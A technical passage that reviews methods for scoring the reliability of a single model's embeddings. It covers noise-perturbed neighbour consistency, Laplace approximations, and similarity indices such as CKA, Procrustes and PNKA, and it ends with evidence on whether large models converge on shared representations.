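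Suppose the anchor is 0.1 from the test input in nine copies and 0.5 away in the tenth. Theorem 2 requires $\varepsilon=0.5$. In Theorem 4, $\varepsilon$ is the fourth root of the average fourth power of these distances, about 0.28. With $L=1$ and $\sigma=0.05$, the bound falls from 0.57 under Theorem 2 to 0.20 under Theorem 4.

The fourth power appears because the proof uses the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality to separate the heads' Lipschitz constants from the distances. If every head has the same constant, this step is unnecessary and the root mean square distance is enough. In this example, $\varepsilon$ is then only 0.18.

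Theorem 4 holds for any distribution of weights, including the one that comes from training with random seeds, so it gives no reason to prefer noise to retraining. It also bounds the disagreement between heads fitted separately to each noisy copy, but nobody intends to use those heads, because a person with one model will build one head on the original weights. Park and colleagues define the reliability of a single model's embedding by the entropy or Brier score of that one head. The theorem gives a reason to try PNC but doesn't bound the quantity that the experiments measure.

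### Results for single models

The tests used the same training methods, networks and datasets as the seed experiments, but Park and colleagues evaluated the ten trained networks in each setting separately and averaged the ten correlations. For SimCLR with ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, PNC had a Kendall's tau of 0.326 with entropy-based reliability, compared with 0.238 for nearest distance and 0.267 for the norm. This means PNC ordered about 66% of image pairs correctly, nearest distance 62% and the norm 63%.

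These are the averages of the published values for the two-class tasks:

| Heads trained on | Reliability measure | PNC | Nearest distance | Norm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| the network's own dataset | entropy | 0.28 | 0.09 | 0.17 |
| the network's own dataset | Brier | 0.21 | 0.11 | 0.13 |
| a new dataset | entropy | 0.21 | −0.02 | 0.15 |
| a new dataset | Brier | 0.13 | −0.02 | 0.09 |

On new datasets, these averages are slightly above those of NC with ten retrained networks (0.19 and 0.12). On the training datasets, they are below NC's averages (0.33 and 0.26). The comparison is loose because NC predicted the reliability of an averaged ensemble, while PNC predicted that of a single network. Still, noisy copies seem to retain much of the value of an ensemble without further training.

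PNC had the highest correlation in 21 of 24 comparisons on the training datasets and 27 of 36 on new ones. The largest gaps were for BYOL. With ResNet-50 trained on TinyImageNet and heads trained on CIFAR-100, the correlation with entropy was 0.337 for PNC, 0.088 for the norm and −0.320 for nearest distance. The negative value means that nearest distance tended to rank the images in the wrong order.

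PNC performed worst relative to the other scores on MoCo with ResNet-50. For this model on CIFAR-10, the correlation with entropy was 0.349 for the norm, 0.348 for nearest distance and 0.321 for PNC. The norm also takes less computation than PNC, because it needs only one pass through the network and no reference set.

That loss came from the choice of noise level. Park and colleagues also report the correlation at the best possible level, which a user could find only with labelled data. At that level PNC would have reached 0.362, beaten both rivals, and come first in all 24 comparisons on the training datasets. Park and colleagues call the loss from spread tuning marginal, which is fair for the average of about 0.02 in correlation but not for a few settings where the loss was much larger. For MoCo with ResNet-50 on CIFAR-100, the correlation with entropy was 0.235 after tuning and 0.297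 at the best level. For BYOL with ResNet-18 on STL-10, it was 0.047 after tuning and 0.118 at the best level.

The published figures for heads that choose among all the classes at once also include the variation between networks, which matters to someone with only one model. For BYOL with ResNet-50, trained on TinyImageNet and tested on STL-10, the average correlation between PNC and the Brier score was 0.024, with a standard deviation of 0.044 across the ten networks. PNC probably ranked images slightly backwards for some of those networks, even though the average correlation was positive in every setting.

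The gap between PNC's correlations with confidence and with accuracy was also wider than NC's. For the same BYOL networks with heads trained on the 20 broad CIFAR-100 categories, PNC had a correlation of 0.556 with entropy and 0.009 with the Brier score. It ordered about 78% of pairs correctly by the head's confidence but did no better than chance by Brier score.

### Noise along the loss gradients

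The basic method gives every weight the same amount of noise. Park and colleagues tried three alternatives on the SimCLR networks, all of which use the training loss as well as the weights. They computed the gradient of the loss for 400 training samples. Each gradient is a direction in the space of all the weights, the one in which that sample's loss changes fastest. With these gradients as the columns of a matrix $G$, any noise vector $\Delta$ splits into two parts:

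$$\Delta_\parallel=G(G^\top G)^{-1}G^\top\Delta\qquad\Delta_\perp=\Delta-\Delta_\parallel$$

The first part is a combination of the 400 gradients, so it changes the losses as much as possible. The second is orthogonal to all of them, so to a first approximation it does not change the 400 losses. The third alternative gives each weight its own noise variance, inversely proportional to its average squared gradient, so weights with a strong effect on the loss receive little noise. The table shows the correlations with entropy on the training datasets, after spread tuning.

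| Noise | ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | ResNet-18, CIFAR-100 | ResNet-50, CIFAR-10 | ResNet-50, CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| equal for all weights | 0.326 | 0.218 | 0.296 | 0.240 |
| along the gradients | 0.357 | 0.248 | 0.362 | 0.255 |
| at right angles to the gradients | 0.319 | 0.212 | 0.264 | 0.211 |
| less for sensitive weights | 0.279 | 0.197 | 0.253 | 0.182 |

Noise along the gradients came first every time, including on the Brier score, even though it produces copies with a higher loss. Noise in the directions that matter most to the loss seems to best separate fragile embeddings from robust ones, which is necessary for a good ranking. Only 400 of the some 25 million directions in ResNet-50 are of this kind. Removing them takes away a tiny fraction of the noise, but it lowered the correlation on CIFAR-10 from 0.296 to 0.264. If this drop isn't chance, a good deal of the useful signal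 lies in very few directions.

Park and colleagues draw a similar conclusion for heads trained on new datasets, but their figures support it only for ResNet-50. For ResNet-18, equal noise did better than gradient noise on all three new datasets. With entropy on CIFAR-100, for example, equal noise scored 0.196 and gradient noise 0.168. This was again partly because tuning did not find the best noise level. On STL-10, gradient noise scored 0.233 after tuning, compared with 0.247 for equal noise, but would have scored 0.276 at its best level.

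### Sensitivity is not the same as disagreement between training runs

A network trained from another seed may have learned something different about an input, whereas a noisy copy is the same solution with slightly altered weights. For example, one training run may place a fox among dogs and another may place it among cats. If the first network places the fox well inside the group of dogs, moderate noise will leave it there, so PNC will be close to 1 even though NC across the two runs is 0. PNC would detect the uncertainty if the fox lay between the dogs and the cats, where a small shift can change its neighbours.

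NC with different seeds captures part of what the training data left undetermined, while PNC captures how stable one network's answer is under perturbation. The two may often coincide, since the network's answer may also be less stable for an input that the data constrains poorly. The similar correlations of NC and PNC with reliability are consistent with this but don't prove it, because two scores can each have a correlation of 0.3 with reliability and still pick out different images. A direct test would compare NC and PNC on the same images, but Park and colleagues don't report one.

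Sensitivity to weight noise also depends on the scale of the weights. ResNets use batch normalisation, which rescales each layer's outputs to a standard range. Multiplying one layer's weights by ten therefore doesn't change the embeddings, as long as the stored scaling constants change to match. But the same noise is now only a tenth as large relative to that layer's weights. Spread tuning sets one noise level for the whole network, so it could compensate if every layer's weights grew tenfold, but not if only one layer's did. Two networks that compute the same function could therefore give an image different PNC scores. NC doesn't have this problem, because it depends only on the embeddings.

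### Feature variance when the copies share their axes

The argument against feature variance was that separately trained networks have unrelated axes. Copies of one network start with the same axes, and mild noise is very unlikely to swap two coordinates or rotate the space by 90 degrees. Raw feature variance might therefore work here, without neighbour lists or a reference set. Park and colleagues leave it out of their single-model comparisons, although they could have calculated it from the same ten copies with almost no extra computation. It is therefore unclear whether comparing neighbours adds anything when the copies share axes.

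There is some reason for doubt about the raw version. Suppose the embedding is $z=Wu$, where $u$ is the output of the layer below and $W$ is a matrix with $d$ rows, and put noise of variance $\sigma^2$ only on the entries of $W$. The expected squared movement of the embedding is

$$\mathbb{E}\,\|\Delta W\,u\|^2=d\,\sigma^2\,\|u\|^2$$

An image whose $u$ is three times as long has nine times the variance. In the seed experiments, longer embeddings tended to be more reliable, so raw variance could again rank the more reliable images as more uncertain. Rescaling the embeddings to length one removes much of this effect.

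Face-recognition researchers have used the spread of unaligned embeddings for years. *SER-FIQ* (2020) estimates whether a photograph is good enough for a face-recognition network to use. It perturbs the network with dropout, which switches off a random subset of neurons, rather than with added noise. Developers often use dropout during training to prevent overfitting, and leaving it on afterwards yields a slightly different network each time. As *Face Quality Estimation and Its Correlation to Demographic and Non-Demographic Bias* (2020) describes it, the method applies 100 dropout patterns to the last layer, averages the Euclidean distances between all pairs of the resulting embeddings, and converts the average to a quality score, with smaller distances giving higher scores. The 100 patterns produce 4,950 pairs, and *On the Applicability of Synthetic Data for Face Recognition* (2021) notes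 that the amount of computation grows with the square of the number of patterns.

### Laplace approximations

A Laplace approximation also perturbs the weights of one network, but it derives the noise from the shape of the training loss. It treats the trained weights $\theta^*$ as the centre of a Gaussian distribution:

$$\theta\sim\mathcal{N}\Big(\theta^*,\ \big(H+\sigma_{\text{prior}}^{-2}I\big)^{-1}\Big)$$

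Here $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives of the loss, which measures its curvature in each direction. The noise is larger in directions where the loss is flatter, because a wider range of weights fits the data about equally well. The noise can grow only up to a limit set by $\sigma_{\text{prior}}$.

The noise in a Laplace approximation is nearly the opposite of noise along the gradients. It resembles the version of PNC with less noise for sensitive weights, which did worst of the four versions on the training datasets. A Laplace approximation is meant to sample other weights that also fit the data, whereas gradient noise is meant to stress the network where it is most sensitive. The poor result doesn't settle which purpose is better, because that version of PNC has no equivalent of $\sigma_{\text{prior}}$, so a few weights with gradients near zero could receive almost all the noise.

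In *Bayesian Metric Learning for Uncertainty Quantification in Image Retrieval*, Warburg, Miani and colleagues (2023) applied the idea to networks that search for matching images. They trained the networks with a contrastive loss that uses labels to decide which images belong together. They then sampled several sets of weights, embedded each image with every set, and fitted a von Mises–Fisher distribution to each image's embeddings. This is a bell-shaped distribution on a sphere, and its concentration $\kappa$ is high when the embeddings point in similar directions.

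The estimate of $\kappa$ depends only on the number of coordinates and on $R$, the length of the average of the vectors. For vectors of length one, feature variance is $1-R^2$, so ranking images by $\kappa$ is the same as ranking them by feature variance on embeddings rescaled to length one. These experiments therefore come close to the comparison that is missing for PNC.

The main test was whether images unlike the training data got higher uncertainty than images similar to it. The score was the AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen unfamiliar image gets higher uncertainty than a randomly chosen familiar one, which is 0.5 for random guessing.

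| Familiar and unfamiliar images | Separately trained ensemble | Dropout | Laplace, added after training | Laplace, used during training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| clothing, handwritten digits | 0.41 | 0.93 | 0.96 | 0.98 |
| CIFAR-10, house numbers | 0.42 | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.78 |
| birds, cars | 0.47 | 0.73 | 0.56 | 0.80 |
| faces, birds | 0.52 | 0.03 | 0.65 | 0.71 |

The separately trained ensembles did no better than guessing, as expected when raw embeddings have unrelated axes. Other causes, such as poor search accuracy, may also have contributed. On the bird photographs, the ensemble's top search result was correct 21% of the time, compared with 62% for a single network.

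Perturbed copies of one network mostly did better, which suggests that sharing axes helps feature variance but isn't enough. With dropout, the face network almost always gave higher uncertainty to faces than to birds. Perhaps it mapped all the birds to nearly the same point and dropout hardly moved them, but Warburg and colleagues don't test this.

The method in the best column updates the Gaussian throughout training, so someone who has downloaded a finished model can't use it. They can use the version that adds the Gaussian after training, but it scored between 0.50 and 0.65 on every test except the easy first one. Warburg and colleagues attribute its instability to the end of training, when the weights move around near a minimum instead of settling in it, and the curvature can change a lot as they move.

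The results also depended on technical choices. The part of the contrastive loss that pushes different images apart can make the curvature negative, which would imply a negative variance, so the curvature must be corrected. Across the six combinations of correction and distance that Warburg and colleagues tried during training, the AUROC for faces and birds ranged from 0.23 to 0.78. They used this comparison to choose the combination for their main experiments, so the result for faces in the table may be somewhat inflated.

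Detecting unfamiliar images is also a different task from ranking familiar ones by reliability. Warburg and colleagues came closer to testing such a ranking when they removed the most uncertain images first and measured how search accuracy changed on the rest. On street photographs from cities the network hadn't seen, the score on this test was 0.63 for a Laplace approximation applied during training, 0.59 for one applied after training and 0.57 for dropout, where higher is better. The most uncertain pictures were blurred, pointed at the pavement or full of vegetation. No published study seems to compare PNC, dropout and Laplace approximations on representation reliability.

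*Post-hoc Probabilistic Vision-Language Models* (2024) applies a Laplace approximation to the last layers of CLIP and SigLIP, two trained models that embed images and captions in a common space. It uses a formula to calculate the uncertainty of the cosine similarity between an image and a caption, so it doesn't need the repeated passes that PNC and dropout require. Cosine similarities have the same meaning in every perturbed copy, even if the copies use different axes. The paper reports better-calibrated predictions than its baselines in classification without task-specific training. *Uncertainty-driven Embedding Convolution* (2025) likewise turns the fixed vectors of trained text-embedding models into probability distributions.

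## Measurements of similarity between different models' embeddings

NC compares how several models treat one input. Most research on comparing embeddings measures how similar two models are over a whole dataset. The resulting indices give one number per pair of models, which can't be used to rank inputs by uncertainty. They still matter here because researchers have tested them against the behaviour of real models, and because some can be split into one score per input.

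### Two indices for a whole dataset

Suppose two models embed the same $n$ inputs. The rows of the matrix $X$ are the first model's embeddings and the rows of the matrix $Y$ are the second's, with each column's average subtracted from that column. $X$ and $Y$ can have different numbers of columns.

Centred kernel alignment (CKA) avoids comparing coordinates by comparing two tables of dot products, $XX^\top$ and $YY^\top$. Each table has one row and one column per input, and each entry measures how similar two inputs are in that model's space. Linear CKA, the usual version, treats the tables as two long vectors and takes the cosine of the angle between them. Kornblith and colleagues, who proposed it for neural networks in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, show that this equals

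$$\text{CKA}(X,Y)=\frac{\|Y^\top X\|_F^2}{\|X^\top X\|_F\,\|Y^\top Y\|_F}$$

where $\|\cdot\|_F$ is the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. CKA is 1 when the two tables are proportional, and its minimum is 0.

Orthogonal Procrustes alignment instead turns one set of embeddings until it lies as close as possible to the other:

1. Centre $X$ and $Y$ as above and divide each by its own $\|\cdot\|_F$. If one is narrower, add columns of zeros.
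2. Compute $X^\top Y$ and factor it as $U\Sigma V^\top$, where $U$ and $V$ are rotations or reflections and $\Sigma$ contains only stretches $\sigma_1,\sigma_2,\dots$ along the axes.
3. Set $R=UV^\top$. No other rotation or reflection brings $XR$ closer to $Y$.
4. The squared distance that remains is $\|Y-XR\|_F^2=2-2\sum_i\sigma_i$, which runs from 0 for a perfect match to 2.

CKA and Procrustes distance stay the same when an embedding is shifted, rotated, reflected or uniformly scaled, or when its coordinates are swapped, but they change when it is stretched unevenly. For example, if an embedding has two uncorrelated coordinates with equal variance, tripling one of them lowers the CKA between the original and the stretched embedding from 1 to 0.78 and raises their squared Procrustes distance from 0 to 0.21, even though a linear head can undo the stretch.

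Canonical correlation analysis (CCA), which Roeder and colleagues used to compare training runs, ignores every invertible linear map. That might seem better suited to linear heads, but Kornblith and colleagues prove that it comes at a price. Suppose an embedding has at least as many coordinates as there are inputs, and no input's embedding is a linear combination of the others. Then some invertible linear map $A$ turns these $n$ vectors into any other $n$ independent vectors. For any two such embeddings $X$ and $X'$, compared with a third embedding $Z$, an index $s$ that ignores these maps must satisfy

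$$s(X,Z)=s(XA,Z)=s(X',Z)$$

With 500 photographs and 512 coordinates, the index therefore gives a well-trained network and a random one the same score. A linear head on 512 coordinates can likewise fit any labels for 500 photographs, so its success on those photographs is no evidence about the embedding. The theorem doesn't apply when inputs outnumber coordinates, so a comparison that allows every linear map needs many more inputs than coordinates.

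Kornblith and colleagues also tested the indices on ten convolutional networks with the same architecture, trained from different seeds. For each layer, they looked for the closest match in every other network. CKA picked the corresponding layer 99.3% of the time, linear regression 45.4% and the best variant of CCA 15.1%. On transformers, the gap largely disappeared. Matching layers is a fairly easy test, because the layers of one network do very different jobs. Estimating uncertainty requires detecting smaller differences, between copies of the same layer in different networks.

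The same experiments suggest that those differences lie in the directions with less variance. In the 64-coordinate layer before the output, two networks trained on the ten classes of CIFAR-10 shared only about ten directions, the ones with the most variance.

### Do the indices track behaviour?

In *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing* (2021), Ding, Denain and Steinhardt tested whether a similarity index responds to changes that matter but not to those that don't. They deleted principal components (the separate directions in which the embeddings vary) from the last layer of BERT, a language model, starting with those of least variance. They counted a change as detectable once it exceeded the typical distance between two models trained from different seeds. They also measured how accurately a linear head could still classify film reviews as positive or negative. Its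 accuracy was 80% with the embedding intact, compared with 50% for guessing.

| Index | Components deleted before the change was detectable | Head's accuracy at that point |
|---|---|---|
| projection-weighted CCA | about 55% | 75% |
| Procrustes | about 85% | 70% |
| CKA | 97% | 63% |

CKA did not detect the loss of more than half of the head's performance above chance. It weights each direction by the square of its variance, so the few directions with the largest variance determine the result. Suppose an embedding has ten directions with variance 1 and ninety with variance 0.1. Deleting the ninety removes 47% of the total variance but lowers CKA only from 1 to 0.96, while the squared Procrustes distance rises from 0 to 0.55.

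Projection-weighted CCA, a variant that gives more weight to the important directions, detected the damage earliest but also gave false alarms. For example, it measured a greater distance between the layer 7s of two BERT models with different random seeds than between layer 7 and any other layer within one of those models.

Ding and colleagues then used Kendall's tau to measure how well each index predicts differences in accuracy. When the models differed in both seed and layer, tau for BERT was between 0.56 and 0.73. It was much lower when only the seeds differed. For 100 copies of BERT that shared the first stage of training but used different seeds for the second, tau was 0.33 for CKA and 0.40 for Procrustes on a test where accuracy ranged from 0 to nearly 60%. For 100 small image networks trained from different seeds and tested on corrupted photographs, tau was 0.04 for CKA and 0.06 for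 Procrustes.

For the image networks, which resemble the ensembles on which Park and colleagues tested NC, the indices were almost no help in predicting which networks would differ in accuracy. However, accuracy is a coarse measure, because two networks can both be right on 90% of photographs and fail on different ones.

The *ReSi* benchmark (Klabunde, Wald and colleagues, 2024) comes closer to what an ensemble measures. It tests 24 similarity indices on image, language and graph networks. One test uses ten networks that differ only in their training seed, and checks whether pairs with more similar embeddings also give more similar probabilities for individual inputs. One of the indices, the Jaccard similarity of nearest neighbours averaged over the dataset, is the average NC for two models, apart from the choice of reference set. The table shows some of the published Spearman rank correlations,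 which, like Kendall's tau, are 1 for identical rankings. A positive value means that similar embeddings go with similar behaviour.

| Index | ResNet-18, accuracy | ResNet-18, probabilities | BERT, accuracy | BERT, probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| neighbours (Jaccard) | −0.11 | 0.36 | 0.17 | 0.54 |
| CKA | 0.36 | 0.30 | −0.06 | 0.48 |
| Procrustes | 0.21 | 0.24 | −0.14 | 0.40 |
| projection-weighted CCA | −0.02 | 0.13 | −0.33 | −0.32 |

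Neighbour overlap tracked the probabilities better than CKA or Procrustes did for both networks, but it did not track ResNet-18's accuracy. This pattern is desirable in an uncertainty score, which concerns individual predictions. Its lead over them was small, however, and a less common index that matches individual neurons between networks reached 0.45 on ResNet-18.

Klabunde and colleagues' other tests check, for example, whether an index can separate networks trained on correct labels from networks trained on random ones. Over all six tests together, neighbour overlap ranked first for image networks. CKA ranked first for language networks, eighth for image networks and eleventh for graph networks. Klabunde and colleagues conclude that no index suits every purpose. For someone who cares most about differences in predictions, they recommend neighbour overlap for images and distance correlation,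 a relative of CKA, for language. This gives some independent support to Park and colleagues' choice of neighbours for photographs, but that choice may not carry over to text.

### What inflates and deflates CKA

CKA can be high for unrelated embeddings. According to *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks* (2024), the standard formula tends to 1 even for random matrices as coordinates outnumber inputs. A short calculation gives the size of the effect. If both embeddings consist of $p$ independent random numbers per input, the expected value is roughly

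$$\text{CKA}\approx\frac{p}{n+p+1}$$

Centered kernel alignment (CKA) overstates the similarity of two embeddings when there are few inputs relative to the number of coordinates. Two 512-coordinate embeddings made of independent random numbers have a CKA of about 0.84 on 100 inputs and 0.05 on 10,000. The bias is usually smaller for real embeddings because they have a few dominant directions. A debiased version of CKA, which can take negative values, corrects for it.

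CKA can also be low for embeddings that are equally useful. *Discovering alternative solutions beyond the simplicity bias in recurrent neural networks* (2025) shows that adding strong irrelevant noise to one of two otherwise identical embeddings can push CKA towards zero when there are many inputs. If the heads don't use the directions that the noise occupies, their predictions stay the same.

In *Reliability of CKA as a Similarity Measure in Deep Learning*, Davari, Horoi and colleagues (2022) argued more generally against relying on CKA. They found it easy to alter embeddings in ways that changed CKA but kept the models' behaviour largely the same. In the most extreme case, described in *Similarity of Neural Network Models*, they started with two identical embeddings and moved a single input in one of them. CKA fell almost to zero, although the classes remained just as easy to separate.

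### One photograph in a hundred

Even a perfect index of similarity between whole embedding spaces would not give the uncertainty of one input. Suppose two models each place 50 photographs of dogs and 50 of other animals on a line. Both put the dogs at 1 and the other animals at −1, except that the second model puts one of the dogs at −1. The models place 99 photographs identically and one at opposite ends of the line, but the index gives a single number for all 100.

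CKA is 0.96, and the squared Procrustes distance is 0.04 out of a possible 2. By both measures the models are nearly the same, yet a head that separates dogs from other animals gives opposite answers for the one photograph on which they disagree. If the models disagree on one photograph out of 10,000, CKA is 0.9996.

*AttnDiff* (2026), a paper on detecting copied language models, contains a bound that makes this general. If $\varepsilon$ is the relative change in the table of dot products, then

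$$1-\text{CKA}\le 2\varepsilon^2$$

A 10% change to the table therefore lowers CKA by at most 0.02. One input affects only one row and one column of the table, so CKA barely changes unless that input's embedding moves very far.

In Davari and colleagues' example, a point moves very far. Suppose the second model puts the odd dog at 1,000 instead of −1. All the dogs are now positive and all the other animals negative, so a head that checks the sign makes no mistakes. But the distant dog dominates the second table, and CKA drops to 0.01. CKA is therefore high when this head labels the photograph differently for the two models and close to zero when the labels match, though neither value identifies the photograph.

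An index that gives more weight to nearby inputs is more sensitive to individual inputs. *Objective drives the consistency of representational similarity across datasets* (2024) found this for a version of CKA that emphasises small distances. That version, which still produces one number per dataset, needed more than ten images per ImageNet class to give stable results, while most other versions were stable at ten.

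A whole-space index such as CKA can also measure how similar the members of an ensemble are. *Enhancing Diversity in Bayesian Deep Learning via Hyperspherical Energy Minimization of CKA* (2024) uses it this way to try to make the members more diverse. Someone using NC could likewise use CKA to check whether ten networks really are ten different solutions.

### Aligning two spaces and measuring what is left

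The squared Procrustes distance is a sum with one term per input. If $h_1(x)$ and $h_2(x)$ are the centred and scaled embeddings of the input $x$,

$$\|Y-XR\|_F^2=\sum_x\big\|h_2(x)-R^\top h_1(x)\big\|^2$$

In the example with the misplaced dog, that one photograph accounts for 99% of the total. Adding the terms together loses the information about which input the models disagree on.

This alignment suggests a per-input score. One embeds a reference set with both models, computes the rotation $R$ from those embeddings, and applies the same centring, scaling and rotation to the embeddings of a new input. The residual, the length of $h_2(x)-R^\top h_1(x)$, measures how far apart the two models place the input after alignment. With more than two models, one can align them all to one model and compute feature variance on the aligned embeddings. The procedure requires a shared reference set but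 not labels or access to the weights. If the reference set has fewer inputs than the embedding has coordinates, part of $R$ is undetermined and some of the residual is arbitrary.

A rotation can't remove a stretch, so the residual can be large even when a head would undo the difference. An unrestricted linear map $A$, fitted by least squares, can also remove stretches. Its residual, $r(x)=h_2(x)-A\,h_1(x)$, estimates the remainder in Nielsen and colleagues' decomposition.

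With such a map, one model's head can also be used on another model's embeddings. This is a simple case of stitching, which joins the early layers of one network to the later layers of another through a small trained layer and measures how well the combination works. *Platonic Representation Hypothesis on World Models* (2026) calls stitching a rigorous test of whether two spaces are interchangeable and traces it to a 2014 paper by Lenc and Vedaldi.

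For a single input $x$, the size of the residual $r(x)$ limits how much stitching can change a prediction. If model 2's head has weights $w$, its scores for the model's own embedding and the translated embedding differ by $w\cdot r(x)$, which is at most $\|w\|\,\|r(x)\|$. If the weights have length 4 and the residual has length 0.2, the scores differ by at most 0.8, and the probabilities from a logistic head differ by at most 0.2.

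Unlike the anchor theorem, this bound doesn't require a nearby reference input or an assumption about the heads' behavior on that input. But it applies to one head used on two embeddings, whereas representation reliability uses each model's own best head. Model 1's best head may differ from the translated head unless the map fits well on the whole population.

Like raw feature variance, the residual tends to grow with the length of the embeddings, so each embedding should probably be scaled to length one before the comparison.

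The residual seems a natural alternative to NC and uses the same models and reference set. But Ding and colleagues report only dataset-level results for Procrustes, and none of the three scores that Park and colleagues compare with NC (nearest distance, norm and feature variance) involves aligning the embeddings. Neither study tests the residual against errors on individual inputs.

### Describing an input by its similarities to anchors

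Another approach avoids fitting a map. Choose some anchors, which are inputs that every model embeds, and describe a new input by its cosine similarity to each of them. With anchors $a_1,\dots,a_m$, the description of $x$ in model $i$ is

$$\rho_i(x)=\big(\text{sim}(h_i(x),h_i(a_1)),\dots,\text{sim}(h_i(x),h_i(a_m))\big)$$

This is a relative representation, which Moschella and colleagues introduced in 2022. According to *Platonic Representation Hypothesis on World Models*, the reasoning behind it is that two models' coordinates differ but their internal geometry, such as the distances between inputs, remains consistent.

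Suppose a model puts a fox at (0.8, 0.6), a dog at (1, 0) and a cat at (0, 1). With the dog and the cat as anchors, the fox's description is its similarity to each, (0.8, 0.6). A second model whose space is rotated by 90 degrees puts the fox at (−0.6, 0.8), the dog at (0, 1) and the cat at (−1, 0), so the fox's description is still (0.8, 0.6). If the second model swapped the dog and the cat but left the fox in place, the description would become (0.6, 0.8). Position $j$ refers to the same anchor in every model, so the difference between two models' descriptions of an input can serve as a score for that input.

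The models only need to use the same anchors, and their embeddings can have different lengths. The description is still sensitive to stretching. Doubling the second coordinate in the original model changes the description to about (0.55, 0.83), although a linear head can compensate for this.

Moschella and colleagues mainly wanted one head to work with several models. A head trained on one model's anchor descriptions can take another model's as input. This requires the descriptions to agree on most inputs, whereas an uncertainty score depends on the inputs for which they disagree. Good results from exchanging heads are therefore not evidence that inputs are unreliable when their descriptions disagree.

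NC is a sparse form of this description. Use the whole reference set as anchors, so that each input has 5,000 similarities. Replace the 100 largest with 1 and all the others with 0, and call the result $b_i(x)$. Each of these vectors has length $\sqrt{100}$, and their dot product counts the neighbours that two models have in common, so

$$\text{sim}\big(b_i(x),b_j(x)\big)=\frac{b_i(x)\cdot b_j(x)}{k}=\frac{|N_i\cap N_j|}{k}$$

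with $k=100$. The right-hand side is the overlap coefficient. NC with that coefficient is exactly the average cosine similarity between models' simplified anchor descriptions.

The simplification discards the distance to each neighbour and all information about the other 4,900 reference inputs. But it also means that NC doesn't change if one model's similarities range from 0.2 to 0.9 and another's from 0.7 to 0.9, as long as the nearest neighbours are the same. This is useful if the order of the neighbours is more consistent across models than the distances are, which recent work on large models suggests is the case.

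### Pointwise kernel alignment

The table of dot products behind CKA also yields a score for each input. Kolling and colleagues propose one in *Investigating the Effects of Fairness Interventions Using Pointwise Representational Similarity* (2023). Their pointwise normalised kernel alignment (PNKA) works in three steps:

1. Embed the same $N$ inputs with both models.
2. For each model, compute the dot products between input $i$ and all $N$ inputs. This is row $i$ of the model's table, $K_1$ or $K_2$.
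3. Take the cosine of the angle between the two rows:

$$\text{PNKA}(i)=\frac{K_1[i]\cdot K_2[i]}{\|K_1[i]\|\,\|K_2[i]\|}$$

PNKA resembles describing each input by its similarities to a set of anchor inputs, but it uses the whole dataset as anchors and dot products instead of cosines. Rotating or uniformly scaling the embeddings doesn't change it. Averaging PNKA over all inputs gives a measure of similarity between the whole embedding spaces, which is related to CKA.

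In the example of the 100 photographs, PNKA identifies the dog that the second model misplaces, which the whole-space indices do not. PNKA is −0.98 for that photograph and 0.98 for each of the other 99. The average is 0.96, about the same as CKA.

However, PNKA shares one of CKA's weaknesses. The directions with the most variance contribute most to every dot product, so differences along a low-variance direction barely affect the score. Suppose the first coordinate separates animals from vehicles, with a typical size of 1, and the second separates red animals from white ones, with a typical size of 0.1. If a fox is at (1, 0.1) in one model and (1, −0.1) in the other, one model represents it as red and the other as white, but its PNKA is 0.9998. NC is more likely to reflect this difference. If the animals have nearly the same first coordinate, the second determines which of them are nearest,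 so the fox has red neighbours in one model and white ones in the other.

Kolling and colleagues developed PNKA to study which inputs move within a model's representation space after a fairness intervention, which changes the model so that it treats groups of people more equally. An input can move far without becoming unreliable, so using PNKA to estimate uncertainty would need a separate test against the errors of heads, as Park and colleagues did for NC.

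### The claim that large models converge

All these comparisons would be simpler if different models learned nearly the same embeddings. Huh and colleagues argued in 2024 that capable models are moving in that direction, and called this the Platonic representation hypothesis, after Plato's idea of a single reality behind appearances. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) states the hypothesis as the claim that models with different architectures, training data and objectives learn surprisingly similar representations, and that the similarity grows as the models get better at their tasks.

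Huh and colleagues' main evidence comes from comparing nearest neighbours. As *Back into Plato's Cave* (2026) describes the procedure, they embedded 1,024 pictures with an image model and the pictures' captions with a language model, found each item's ten nearest neighbours in each space, and averaged the share of neighbours that the two lists had in common. This is NC with two models and the overlap coefficient, averaged over the dataset. They found that the overlap between language and image models rose as the language models got better at predicting text.

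Whole-space indices had suggested the same trend. Kornblith and colleagues, for example, reported in 2019 that CKA between networks approaches 1 as they get wider. But width can raise CKA even when the embeddings have nothing in common. The formula above for random embeddings gives two unrelated models a CKA of about 0.43 on 1,024 inputs if their embeddings have 768 coordinates each, and about 0.80 if they have 4,096. Larger models usually have wider embeddings, so a rise in CKA with model size may be partly an artefact of width.

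In *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) corrected for this with a permutation test. They shuffled one model's inputs so that each picture was paired with the wrong input to the other model, recomputed the score, and repeated this many times. The shuffled scores are what the index gives for models of this size when nothing matches, and only the part of the real score above that level counts as similarity.

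After this correction, most of the apparent convergence disappeared for indices that compare whole spaces, but neighbour overlap between image and language models remained. According to *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026), which summarises the results, the upward trends with model size largely vanished for CKA, Procrustes and a variant of CCA but persisted for three neighbour measures. This may be partly because the problem affects neighbour overlap much less. When the pairing between the two models' embeddings is shuffled, two lists of ten neighbours, each drawn from 1,023 candidates, share about 1% of their entries on average, however wide the embeddings are.

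Gröger and colleagues also found that an input's neighbours are similar across models, but its distances to them are not. They therefore propose that models converge on shared local neighbourhoods rather than on a common geometry. If distances differ even for inputs that the models treat alike, a score based on full anchor descriptions would count those differences as uncertainty, while a score based on neighbour lists would not. The finding therefore supports the design of NC, but it comes from averages over datasets, so it doesn't show that exceptions to this pattern are errors.

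*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* points out a gap in this argument. CKA compares the sizes of similarities across the whole space, while neighbour overlap compares only their order within local parts of it. A difference between the two indices therefore doesn't show whether models agree locally rather than globally, or on the order of similarities rather than their sizes.

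The amount of agreement is also in dispute. *Back into Plato's Cave* repeated the comparison with up to a million captioned pictures instead of 1,024. The link between overlap and the quality of the language model weakened, and overlap was only about 1%. With ten neighbours, that is about a thousand times what chance would produce, but the two lists share only one neighbour for every ten pictures. The paper interprets this as partial, coarse agreement rather than convergence. In a set of 1,024 pictures, the nearest neighbours of a fox may be the few other animals. A set of a million contains many foxes, so the models have to agree on finer details.

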